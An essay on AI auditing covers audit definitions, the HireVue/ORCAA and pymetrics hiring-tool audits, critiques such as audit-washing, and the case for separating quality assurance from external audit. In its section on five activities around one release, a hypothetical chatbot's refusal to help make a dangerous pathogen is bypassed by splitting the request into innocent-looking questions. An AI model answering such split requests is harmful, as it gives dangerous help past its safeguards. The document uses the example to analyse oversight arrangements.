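# Who Holds AI Auditors to Account: The Critique of the AI Auditing Industry and the Separation of Internal Quality Assurance from External Audit

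## What an AI audit is

In an AI audit, someone examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports what they find. The system might rank job applicants, estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, or answer questions in a chatbot. Companies commission some audits to reassure their customers, regulators carry out others during investigations, and journalists and academics conduct their own without asking the company's permission. All of these audits respond to a lack of information, because the people who build a system know much more about it than those who buy it, supervise it or live with its decisions. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four British regulators, presents the audit as one way to narrow that gap, by having a specialist review the system and tell the others what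 it does.

People use the word "audit" loosely. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, observed that writers sometimes treat auditing, evaluation, impact assessment and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to expose its weaknesses) as the same thing and sometimes as quite distinct. Without an agreed definition, a buyer cannot easily check a seller's claim that its product has passed an audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, warned that such claims could make bias and harm worse.

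### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization has a general definition of an audit, not specific to AI, which the European Union Agency for Railways reprints in *Audit*, a page of its guidance on safety management. It defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets the criteria. Auditors must have no responsibility for what they audit. Somebody also has to read the result, so an audit has five parts: a subject, criteria, evidence, a finding and an audience.

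An imaginary company sells software for ranking job applicants, and an auditor wants to know whether it treats men and women alike. The subject of the audit is one version of the software, as one large employer uses it. The auditor chooses the four-fifths rule as the criterion. Under this rule of thumb in American employment law, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The evidence is a year of the employer's records, in which the software shortlisted 200 of the 400 men who applied (50%) and 105 of the 300 women (35%). The women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold, so the auditor reports that the software failed the test.

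A different criterion might have led to a different finding. If the auditor had asked whether men and women with the same qualifications received similar ranks, these figures could not have answered the question, because they do not include qualifications. This is why the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum holds that an audit without commonly agreed standards can provide advice but no assurance.

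Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count a study as an audit only if it examines a specific, named target and serves accountability, meaning that someone could use the result to judge the technology. This definition excludes research on fairness in the abstract and tests on a model that the researchers trained themselves for the purpose.

Engineers read an audit to learn what to fix, managers to learn whether the product suits its purpose, regulators to learn whether it is lawful, and applicants to learn why it turned them down. A short memo that satisfies the engineers may be useless to an applicant, who has never seen the software and cannot tell what the memo omits.

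### Quality assurance, internal audit and external audit

The imaginary hiring company will examine its software many times before anyone outside does. Before a release, its engineers run old applications through the program, notice that it marks down people who took a career break, and retrain it. They might pay a consultant to look for similar faults. All of this is quality assurance, which means the checks a developer runs, or commissions for its own use, to find and fix faults in its product.

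Internal audit, by contrast, is done by a unit that had no hand in building the software and reports to the board, not to the head of product. It checks whether the engineers ran the tests company policy requires, whether they recorded the career-break fault, and whether the repair held. Its members are employees, with an employee's access to code and colleagues, but in principle nobody on the product team can tell them what to conclude. Companies often call this arrangement "three lines of defence". In Bogen's account, developers manage the risks of their own product, compliance and risk staff give them rules and tools and oversee the effort, and internal auditors review whether the risk management works.

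In an external audit, an outside body examines the software or the company and reports its conclusion to other people, such as the employers who buy the product, the applicants it ranks, or a regulator. The consultant who looked for faults may run the same tests on the same data, but gives any bad result to the company, which decides what to do about it. An external auditor's readers expect to be told about a bad result.

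In practice, the line between checking and auditing is less clear, and where it should run is disputed. METR, a research organisation, has developed and run tests with leading AI companies, but Bogen notes that METR itself has said this work should not be mistaken for meaningful oversight. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) classifies work by outside contractors as self-assessment unless robust safeguards protect them against conflicts of interest. Birhane and colleagues, by contrast, count an in-house examination as an audit if the examiners are adequately separate from the system's builders.

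### Two meanings of "third party"

Another set of terms classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) gives the strict definitions. The company conducts a first-party audit itself, a contractor it hires conducts a second-party audit, and a body that has no contract with the company conducts a third-party audit. In hiring, for example, a company's internal audit unit is a first party, a consulting firm it pays for a report is a second party, and a newspaper that sends it fake job applications is a third party.

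Many laws, firms and researchers use "third party" more broadly, for any outsider who is supposed to be independent, paid or not. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes something close to this as the convention. Under that convention, a second party is typically a customer checking that a supplier has kept to its contract, such as a public agency testing the AI it buys. A third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit. One of the paper's examples of a third party is Business for Social Responsibility, the non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. In the strict sense, that was a second-party audit. The broader sense is also common in the current debate about the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for "third-party" verification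 of developers' safety and security claims by auditors with deep access to confidential information. Developers today typically grant such access through individually negotiated contracts.

The meanings of "internal" and "external" also vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines an external auditor as one hired by the organisation being audited, and a third-party auditor as one the organisation does not hire. Birhane and colleagues class any auditor under contract to the organisation as internal, including the "independent auditors" whom the largest online platforms must engage under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The same firm doing the same job may therefore be called an internal, external, second-party or third-party auditor, depending on the paper. Raji and colleagues noticed this inconsistency and drew the sensible lesson that one should look past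 the label to who chose the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor may see.

### What an auditor can examine

An auditor can examine a system's outputs, its components, how the company runs it, or whether any of this complies with the law. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum calls the main approaches empirical, technical and governance audits. In an empirical audit, the auditor compares inputs with outputs, as in the shortlisting example. In a technical audit, the auditor inspects the system's data, source code and method. Australia's competition regulator did this to the hotel site Trivago and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over the cheapest rooms. In a governance audit, the auditor examines the company's controls, including its policies and records, and whether the staff who are supposed to oversee the system scrutinise its recommendations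 or approve them without question.

A finding on one of these subjects is weak evidence about the others. Outputs can show that something is wrong without showing why. Bogen notes that a system may also pass statistical tests for bias and still rely on unacceptable stereotypes. The hiring software, for example, could shortlist men and women at the same rate while marking women down for career breaks and up for something equally irrelevant. Good controls don't guarantee good outputs either, since a company can follow a careful testing policy that omits an important test.

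Whether a system complies with the law is another question. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, advertised that its product was 100% accurate across all demographic groups, as measured by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that the company was at the same time facing legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union over how it had obtained its photographs of faces. Even a correct accuracy figure would not show whether Clearview could lawfully collect those photographs.

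Brundage and colleagues, writing about the developers of the most capable models, use the term "abstraction error" for treating a test of one component as enough to judge the whole system or company. A model that behaves well in every test can still be easy to steal, and it can cause harm inside the company without ever reaching a customer.

Audit findings can also become outdated. Developers retrain many systems after release, some every week or every day, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum warns that earlier performance figures may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A finding about one use of a system also may not apply to another. For example, a ranking program that treats applicants for warehouse jobs evenly may not do so for applicants to a law firm.

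### From housing tests to paid auditors

Algorithm auditing draws at least as much on research on discrimination as on accountancy. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised field experiments called audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers later applied the method to hiring by sending employers equivalent CVs, some from an "Emily" and some from a "Lakisha", and comparing the responses. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed using the method to study internet platforms. They saw one large difference, which was that the housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords in general, while an algorithm auditor is usually investigating a particular company.

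Their opening example was much older than the internet platforms. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were booking flights on most airlines through Sabre, American Airlines' computer system. Employees at American learned that agents tended to choose the first flight listed, and they adjusted the display to favour American's own flights, which they called "screen science". Other airlines with booking systems did the same. In *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), an opinion on the rules that followed, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit explained one method with a hypothetical example. Frontier has a flight from Denver to New York at noon, and United has an identical one at 12:25. United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to Frontier's flight, which is then sorted as if it left at 12:30 and listed below United's. The screen had room for only eight flights,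 so a few such penalties could push a convenient one off it.

Travel agents and rival airlines complained to Congress, and at its request the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Justice Department began to investigate in 1982. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was the "competitive raison d'etre" of the system. The Board issued its rules in July 1984, and they took effect that November, according to the General Accounting Office's *Airline Competition* (1986). Airlines with booking systems had to keep their displays unbiased. Sandvig and colleagues write that these airlines also had to tell anyone who asked which criteria determined the order of flights and how much weight each carried.

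The Board could turn its findings into binding rules, but most later outsiders could only publicise theirs. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a study of a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Its reporters had no contract with Northpointe, which sold the tool. They used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, matched them with later criminal records, and counted every score above "low" as higher risk. For defendants with two years of follow-up, the results look quite different under two criteria.

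| Criterion | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, how many had the tool rated higher risk? | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Of those rated higher risk, how many did reoffend? | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The tool did badly when judged by the share of false alarms that fell on each group, but it came close to passing when judged by whether a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. ProPublica gave priority to the false alarms. Other researchers soon criticized its statistics and denied that ProPublica had shown any bias.

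Outsiders also caught a problem that official testers had missed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face recognition products, but Raji and colleagues note that it did not measure differences between demographic groups until after Gender Shades, an audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaigning group. It then found that some error rates were up to 100 times higher for Asian and African American people than for white men.

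From about 2020, a paid auditing trade grew alongside this work, and hiring software was among the early products it audited. HireVue, which sold assessments based on video interviews, hired the auditing firm ORCAA and required readers to accept a legal agreement before they could see the report. A rival, pymetrics, let university researchers examine its product under different terms, which Bogen describes. The researchers published their contract and budget, were paid through a grant to their university before delivering any results, and kept the right to publish their findings, except for proprietary information. Other scholars still saw a conflict of interest. *Who Audits the Auditors?* later catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work. In Britain, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum found that, outside highly regulated sectors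 such as health and aviation, auditors could enter the market without any assurance of their quality.

In a Marketplace interview, *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock said that in-house auditors are well placed to do excellent work but do not disclose the problems they find. Hired auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, and auditors with no contract publish their findings but have the least access to the system. There are exceptions. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), users noticed in 2020 that Twitter's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter then tested the tool and confirmed the bias. Still, readers of an audit report can seldom repeat the work, so they must decide on other grounds whether to trust the auditor.

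## The case against the AI auditing industry

*The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, a 2021 op-ed by New York University researcher Mona Sloane, was an early attack on the AI auditing industry. Sloane thought auditing was a promising idea but objected to what companies were selling under that name. Start-ups were already offering to check models for bias or legal compliance, although there was no agreed definition of an "algorithmic audit". Sloane warned that audits, however rigorous they sound, could end up as "toothless reputation polishers" or, worse, legitimise technologies that should not exist because they rest on pseudoscience.

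The charge about pseudoscience is more fundamental than the charge about weak audits. Clearer standards might strengthen a weak audit, but they would not fix one that tests for the wrong thing. Software marketed as detecting honesty from people's faces could treat men and women exactly alike and pass a strict bias audit, yet still give an employer no information about anyone's honesty.

### Bias audits of tools that may not work

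Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, apply this argument to hiring software. They describe an employer that uses three tools in sequence. The first finds people and encourages them to apply, the second ranks their CVs, and the third analyses a video interview to judge whether each candidate is trustworthy. Suppose an auditor tests the CV tool for gender bias and the company corrects every fault. If the recruiting tool mostly approached men, the CV tool will still rank a pool of mostly men, and an audit of the CV tool alone will miss this.

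The video tool can work only if a person's face reveals whether they are trustworthy, and Sloane and colleagues hold that such claims have largely failed scientific testing. There is little point in asking whether the tool works "as intended" when the intention makes no sense. In their account, auditing firms mostly skipped this problem and measured differences between legally protected groups, usually looking only at a narrow set of concerns that the developer had chosen in advance.

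Their remedy is a worksheet with seven entries. The first five give the tool's name, the stage of hiring where employers use it, its goal, its data and how it works. The sixth is the assumption that makes the tool seem useful, and the seventh is where that assumption came from and what its critics have said. For software that infers personality from tone of voice, the assumption is that voices reveal character. The auditor would trace that idea back through psychological profiling to physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the face. Job applicants could fill in some of the worksheet from a vendor's advertising, but completing it requires interviewing the developers.

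This list is good, but it doesn't explain why a vendor would pay anyone to ask the last two questions. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author, had run an auditing start-up called Parity. She told VentureBeat (*What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, 2021) that she feared start-ups under pressure to grow would sign off on weak audits.

### How an accurate audit can mislead

An audit can mislead the public even if the auditor does not lie. The critics describe a series of ordinary business decisions, each of which can bias the result towards the company.

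The case against the industry begins with the fact that companies can choose whether to commission an audit at all. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), ORCAA founder Cathy O'Neil said the most common reason she did not get a job was that the company's lawyers worried an auditor would find a problem the company could not fix. The company could then no longer plausibly deny knowing about the problem. If she is right, the companies with most to worry about may be the least likely to hire an auditor.

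A company that does want an audit can shop around for an auditor. Chowdhury said she had turned down companies that insisted on reviewing an audit before its public release, but those companies were free to ask someone else. In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (2021), Alex Engler argued that an auditing firm may care about its reputation and professional standards, but its survival will depend on selling its services. Experiments in other industries have tested how much payment influences what auditors report. Engler's argument, however, doesn't depend on any individual auditor yielding to that influence, only on companies preferring accommodating auditors.

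The company and the auditor then agree on the scope. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* (2022) observed that auditors of hiring tools had many frameworks to choose from but little technical guidance, so they defined their own scope. A company can steer the auditor towards its best-tested product or a question it expects to pass. It may do so unintentionally, by choosing a narrow audit because it is cheaper.

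The company also decides what the auditor may see. Some auditors told The Markup that technology companies were not always forthcoming, even with auditors they had hired. An auditor who seeks more information without permission may break computer access laws.

An AI auditor has usually signed a nondisclosure agreement, so the company that commissioned the audit can publish the report, withhold it or quote only its most favourable sentence. Raji and colleagues count this among the known weaknesses of audits in other fields. If ten companies commission audits and only the six with good results publish them, readers will see six accurate, favourable reports and have no way to learn that the other four products failed.

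The German Marshall Fund paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Tréhu, 2022) popularised the term "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for audits that let a company claim credit for responsible conduct without doing the work. One of its examples is the outside assessment of a company's privacy programme that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires when it settles a privacy case. The assessor checks whether the company has met its own goals, which is a lower bar than an external standard. Google submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it several times during the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping laws.

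A financial auditor that does bad work sometimes loses its reputation and business, but a careless AI auditor may never do so, because its failures are easier to hide. The accounting firm Ernst & Young suffered badly after it missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at Wirecard, a German payments company. Engler points out that Wirecard's collapse made the failure impossible to hide. A company with a discriminatory hiring tool will not go bankrupt because of it, and rejected applicants seldom learn why they were turned down.

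### What ORCAA examined and what HireVue announced

HireVue had good reason to want a favourable report. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaigning group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the company's video assessments were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021). At the time, the assessments scored candidates' faces as well as their words.

O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, did its work in April and May 2020. Its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of one kind of product, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. Candidates answer interview questions on a webcam and play psychometric games, and algorithms turn the results into eight scores for qualities such as Adaptability and Problem Solving. The highest-ranked candidates go on to an interview, the lowest-ranked are rejected, and a person reviews the rest.

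The audit was mostly a structured conversation. ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, one of its customers, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the system could fail them. It arranged their concerns on a grid, agreed with HireVue which were most pressing, and drew up lists of tasks. It also read HireVue's documentation. Engler noted that ORCAA did not analyse the company's data or models itself. But HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) that the company had supplied every analysis ORCAA requested. The conclusion that the assessments met the four-fifths rule therefore depended heavily on HireVue's account of its own tests.

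ORCAA considered the validity of the scores only in a limited sense. It asked whether the algorithms predicted the scores that trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have achieved in psychometric tests, and concluded that they did. This does not show whether someone with a high Adaptability score goes on to do the job well, which is Sloane's concern. HireVue hired a different firm, Landers Workforce Science, to review its occupational psychology, and announced in April 2021 that the firm had found no weaknesses that "critically undermine" its approach. This partly answers Sloane's objection, though HireVue had again chosen the reviewer.

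ORCAA was candid about the limits of its work, but HireVue was much less so in its press release (HireVue, 2021) and its blog post *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021).

| Point | ORCAA's report | HireVue's publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Was the case typical? | "not necessarily common or representative" of the business | "a representative use case" (press release) |
| What worked as advertised? | "The assessments", in a report confined to one use of ready-made assessments | "[HireVue] assessments" (press release); "The HireVue assessments", inside the quotation marks (blog) |
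| What did the audit leave out? | Custom assessments, which HireVue designs around a particular employer's needs | Not mentioned |
| Did anyone check the repairs? | No, ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances | Not mentioned |

The inserted word changes which assessments the sentence covers. A personnel manager who reads that HireVue assessments work as advertised will naturally assume that this includes the custom ones, which ORCAA never examined.

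HireVue defended itself on several points. The press release did name the early-career assessment, and Zuloaga told The Markup that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. That may be true, but ORCAA had urged the company to pick a "challenging" case because hard cases are more informative. Zuloaga's blog post called the case both challenging and representative. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, also rejected Engler's accusation that the company had mischaracterised the results.

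On the day it released the audit, HireVue announced that it had stopped including facial analysis in new assessments. It presented this as a separate decision, and ORCAA's report confirms that the phase-out had begun before the audit. According to VentureBeat, an executive said in 2019 that facial analysis could account for 10% to 30% of a competency score. In *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021), Zuloaga said that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Parker credited the change to bad press and an internal review. HireVue therefore dropped the most dubious part of its product because of outside complaints and its own data, without a hired auditor having to reject it.

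### The pymetrics audit and its limits

The audit of pymetrics is a harder case for the critics, because the auditors had thought about most of these problems beforehand. Pymetrics sold games that it claimed measured job applicants' mental qualities. An employer asked 50 to 100 of its best workers to play them. Pymetrics then trained a model to find applicants who played similarly, and tested the model on more than 10,000 past players who had given their race and gender. Pymetrics promised not to release any model that failed the four-fifths rule.

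Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University audited this process at pymetrics in the summer of 2020. They published their contract, took payment in advance, kept their tests secret from pymetrics during the audit, and retained the final say over what they wrote. Pymetrics had 30 days to repair any fault before the team disclosed it. Wilson also signed an agreement not to work for a competitor, and the team posted the agreement on a page called *Algorithm Audits*.

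Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) had far more access than ORCAA. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, they report that they read the source code, confirmed that it applied the four-fifths rule correctly, and found that the models did not use race or gender as inputs. They then tried to cheat the system as a dishonest employer might, for example by having one worker play the games 50 times and passing the results off as 50 people. By manipulating the training data, the auditors could produce models that failed the fairness test, but they could not get those models past the test.

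The process was weaker where it depended on people, because the software did not stop a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the test and releasing a biased model. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by another data scientist, and the auditors thought these gave reasonable assurance.

This is real evidence, and much stronger than what ORCAA had, but it supports only a narrow claim whose limits the two sides had agreed in advance. The auditors promised not to question the four-fifths rule, the categories of race and gender, or the decision to ignore combinations of them. The last promise is a large concession. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the software passes 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 36 Black women. Women pass at 43% and men at 50%, a ratio of 0.86, and the ratio for Black and white applicants is the same.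 The software therefore clears the four-fifths threshold for both gender and race, even though Black women pass at only 0.72 times the rate of every other group.

The auditors also did not ask whether the games measured anything relevant to work. Wilson told HR Brew that he did not feel qualified to judge, since he was not a cognitive scientist. His honest answer is a fair illustration of Sloane's complaint. Sloane and colleagues cite this audit as an example of the usual focus on bias across protected groups. Frida Polli, who ran pymetrics, said a study of the games' validity was under review for publication.

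The audit also has smaller gaps. Pymetrics supplied the samples of its past work, and the auditors assumed good faith, though they also watched an employee train and release a model. They did not examine the company's yearly checks on models already in use, and Engler noted that they published no bias figures for finished models. The audit therefore covers how pymetrics tested its models before release, and provides little evidence about what happened to real applicants afterwards. Four of the conference paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to the paper, these four did not write or alter the methods or results, and the earlier report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, lists only the four academics.

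Engler thought it significant that academics with other income did the thorough audit, while a firm that depended on its fees did the thin one. Two cases cannot establish that income explains the difference, which may be due as much to what each company asked for. But they do show that a company can pay for an audit without controlling all of it, and that strong safeguards on payment and publication do not stop an auditor from agreeing to a narrow question.

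### When a company publishes a harsh audit

Sometimes a company pays for a highly critical audit, publishes it and carries on as before. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. In their 89-page final report in July 2020, they wrote that Facebook's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump was a significant setback for civil rights, and that the company's approach remained "too reactive and piecemeal".

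This case shows that paid auditors do not always flatter their clients. Goodman and Tréhu accept that these auditors were independent enough, and locate the failure in what came next. No standard defined what it would mean to pass, and nothing obliged Facebook to act. Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color of Change called the recommendations a road map without a vehicle. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all.

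The audit was not mainly about algorithms, and Murphy later defended it, writing that it had produced important, tangible results that Facebook's subsequent crises overshadowed. Still, the audit suggests that independence solves only part of the problem. An independent auditor who cannot compel a response has to rely on the company wanting to avoid embarrassment, and Facebook had already withstood a good deal of it by 2020.

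### Ritual, and audits in place of rules

The suspicion that auditing can become a ritual predates AI auditing. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power wrote about the spread of auditing from company accounts into public services such as hospitals and universities. He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, and that organisations respond by producing records auditors can check. The process reassures everyone, but it may never become clear whether the work has improved. The same criticism applies to an AI auditor who confirms that a company has a testing policy but never runs a test.

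The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cites Power's book in a broader attack from 2023. Its objection would hold even if every auditor were competent and honest. Audits, impact assessments and rules giving researchers access to data are procedures that require a company to inspect, document or disclose something, whereas a bright-line rule forbids a practice outright. A legislature worried about facial analysis in hiring, for instance, could ban it. If it requires an audit instead, companies may go on scoring faces as long as someone checks the scores for bias. AI Now thinks companies can absorb these procedures as a cost of doing business, and that working on them takes campaigners' and officials' effort away from stronger measures, including limits on the market power of the largest firms.

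AI Now cites as evidence that the industry seems to like the arrangement. Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and others launched their own auditing tools, and a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing in 2022 that prescriptive regulation was premature and voluntary frameworks were welcome. This shows what business lobbyists preferred, but it is much harder to show that lawmakers would have passed the stricter rules if audits had not been on offer. A company that thought its product was sound would likely also prefer audits to bans.

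AI Now's argument about vague standards is stronger. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits concerning systemic risks to fundamental rights, a phrase broad enough to give auditors a great deal of discretion. Deloitte, one of the large accounting firms, had already proposed using its own methods in the absence of specific ones. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) goes further, warning that as traditional auditors move into the field, the more ambitious technical ideas may be lost to standardisation, subcontracting and tight deadlines.

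AI Now contrasts such work with the Australian regulator's investigation of Trivago, where officials examined an algorithm to decide whether the company had broken a particular law. AI Now rejects inspection that replaces a decision about what companies may do. Its position is compatible with inspection that enforces such a decision, since even a ban needs someone to check that companies obey it.

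Audits can also cut off debate about a system. Geiger and colleagues (2024) write that people with a stake in a system are usually expected to drop their objections once it is certified as passing. An applicant who thinks a personality test is nonsense then has to argue against a certificate, even if the certificate doesn't address that objection.

### The auditors' replies

ORCAA's defenders can point to a change HireVue made after the audit. HireVue's system had set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they seemed to contain too little for the algorithm to score. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that this share differed between ethnic groups. HireVue traced much of the difference to very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. It began scoring those answers by algorithm, and the gap in referrals to human scorers closed. Kahn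 thought the exercise showed a company taking bias seriously and held it up as an example to others.

The repair is a real result, and nobody outside the company would have found the fault. It is less clear how much the repair helped, because ORCAA reports that the groups now go to human review at similar rates but gives no figures for how the affected candidates fared once an algorithm scored them. A candidate who says "I don't know" might do better with a sympathetic human reviewer than with the algorithm.

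Auditors also reply that they cannot be blamed for a client's press release. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring start-up Arthur, called ORCAA's analysis very thoughtful but accused HireVue of turning it into marketing and thereby damaging the whole field. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, told VentureBeat that complaints about the release should be linked to the lack of legal standards. He suggested requiring companies to disclose audit reports much as listed companies disclose their accounts.

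This is a fair defence of ORCAA's findings, but a less convincing one of the arrangement. When the dispute broke out, O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit, so the person best placed to correct the company's version did not do so. The report also contained praise that a press office could use. It closed by saying that HireVue's decision to seek an audit was to its credit and showed that it "cares about issues of fairness and bias". ORCAA was poorly placed to say this because it had taken the company's word for its repairs.

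The auditors have a better case against the charge that their audits are too narrow. ORCAA has argued that the same algorithm can need quite different audits depending on who uses it and for what, so an audit has to start from a particular setting and the harms people might suffer there. O'Neil said in 2021 that she would never take on a job like "auditing Facebook", because the harms were too diffuse. She also rejects the view that a serious audit needs access to a system's internals. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe, defends testing from the outside. If she is right about scope, the broad audit that critics seem to want may not exist, and the remedy for a narrow audit is to describe its scope accurately.

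Without an audit, the public may learn even less. Amazon found that its own CV-screening tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down, but told nobody. The public learned of it only when a Reuters reporter found out a few years later. Engler, who criticised HireVue harshly, conceded that its audit gave the public marginally more information than Amazon had. Even an inconclusive audit can be useful. In the cases that Geiger and colleagues studied, no audit settled the dispute that had prompted it, but each allowed people to raise wider questions about how an institution was using its software.

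Ryan Carrier, who runs the certification body ForHumanity, told HR Brew that the reports HireVue and pymetrics had obtained were not audits. Without independent standards, certified practitioners and a ban on feeding advice back to the company, each was "a consulting gig". ForHumanity offers training in AI auditing, so it stands to gain if the market agrees. But Engler, who had nothing to sell, reached a similar view of the HireVue report, which he thought might count as a case study or a review under proper standards. On that reading, ORCAA did useful work for HireVue, of the kind a company commissions to improve its product, and the problem was that HireVue presented it publicly as an audit.

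## The case for separating quality assurance from audit

Carrier's objection to the HireVue and pymetrics reports amounts to a proposal to call checks that serve the developer "quality assurance" and keep "audit" for work whose conclusion outsiders can rely on. A company could still pay anyone to look for faults in its product, but it could not announce that the product had passed an audit.

People who want some separation between quality assurance and audit draw the line in different places. Carrier would bar an auditor from advising the company at all. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* concentrates on external audits of compliance with a law or standard. These audits have to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, so that readers can act on them. The paper lists rules against cross-selling, in which an auditor sells other services to the company it audits,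 as a possible safeguard.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, distinguish quality assurance from audit by what each measures. An AI system can pass every engineering test and still treat people unfairly, just as a power station can produce electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings. They therefore want a separate structure to check for social harm. But they call this check an audit even when employees do it, and they write that its goals are similar to those of quality assurance. By their definition, a company team that tests a product for racial bias and helps the engineers fix it is conducting an audit. Carrier would disagree, because advising the engineers is enough to disqualify the team's work as an audit.

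### Five activities around one release

An imaginary developer is about to release a chatbot that should refuse to help anyone make a dangerous pathogen, but a user who splits the request into several innocent-looking questions gets the answers. Five groups might discover this fault.

| Activity | Who directs it? | Who pays? | Who sees the result? | Who can act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' tests | The product team | The developer | The product team | The product team, by repairing the model |
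| Hired red team | The developer, which sets the targets | The developer | The staff who hired the team | The developer, by repairing the model or accepting the risk |
| Internal audit unit | The head of internal audit, who answers to the board | The developer | The board and senior managers | The board, by delaying the release |
| Hired compliance auditor | The auditor, within a scope set by contract or law | The developer | The developer, and outsiders if the contract or the law provides for it | The developer, and any regulator or customer who sees the report |
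| Uninvited academic test | The academics | A university or a grant | Everyone, once the academics publish | Anyone, though nobody has to |

The engineers' tests are quality assurance. So is the red team's work, although its members come from outside and may be better at it than the in-house staff. They report the fault to the person who hired them, and that person decides whether to delay the release. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a survey of current practice, treats testing before release similarly, as informing decisions about the terms of release and the design of safeguards.

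The internal audit unit might find that the engineers had recorded the fault in March and marked it as solved without testing the repair, even if the unit never finds the fault on its own. The board needs this finding about the company's controls, but the public doesn't receive it.

An auditor hired to check whether a developer followed its published safety policy is the hardest to classify as either internal quality assurance or external audit. If the report goes to a regulator whatever it concludes, outsiders can at least trust that the regulator would have seen a bad result. If the developer can withhold a bad report, the same auditor using the same methods is only advising the developer privately. The contract determines which arrangement applies, but people who read a press release about the audit seldom see the contract.

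The academics publish their result, but usually after the release. Birhane and colleagues point out that such auditors are vulnerable to retaliation by the company and to attacks on their methods.

Whether someone is an employee or an outsider is therefore a poor guide to the kind of work they do. The last two columns of the table are more useful because they record whether a bad result can reach someone who is free to act against the developer's wishes.

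### Who wants the bad news

A developer that pays for quality assurance wants to hear about faults. It would much rather learn of the pathogen fault from its red team than later from a newspaper, and it may not rehire a red team that finds nothing. In an external audit, the same fault goes into a report that customers will read, which can reduce the developer's sales, so the developer has reason to be pleased with an auditor that finds nothing. A firm that does both jobs for the same developer can therefore please it by finding faults in one job and by finding none in the other.

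Confidentiality also makes quality assurance more effective, while it undermines an audit. Engineers are more likely to record an embarrassing fault if the record stays inside the company. If every internal test could end up in a public report, they might record less, or their lawyers might tell them to. Using separate names for the two activities would let a company keep its quality assurance confidential without raising suspicions of a cover-up, as long as it did not use that work to vouch for itself in public.

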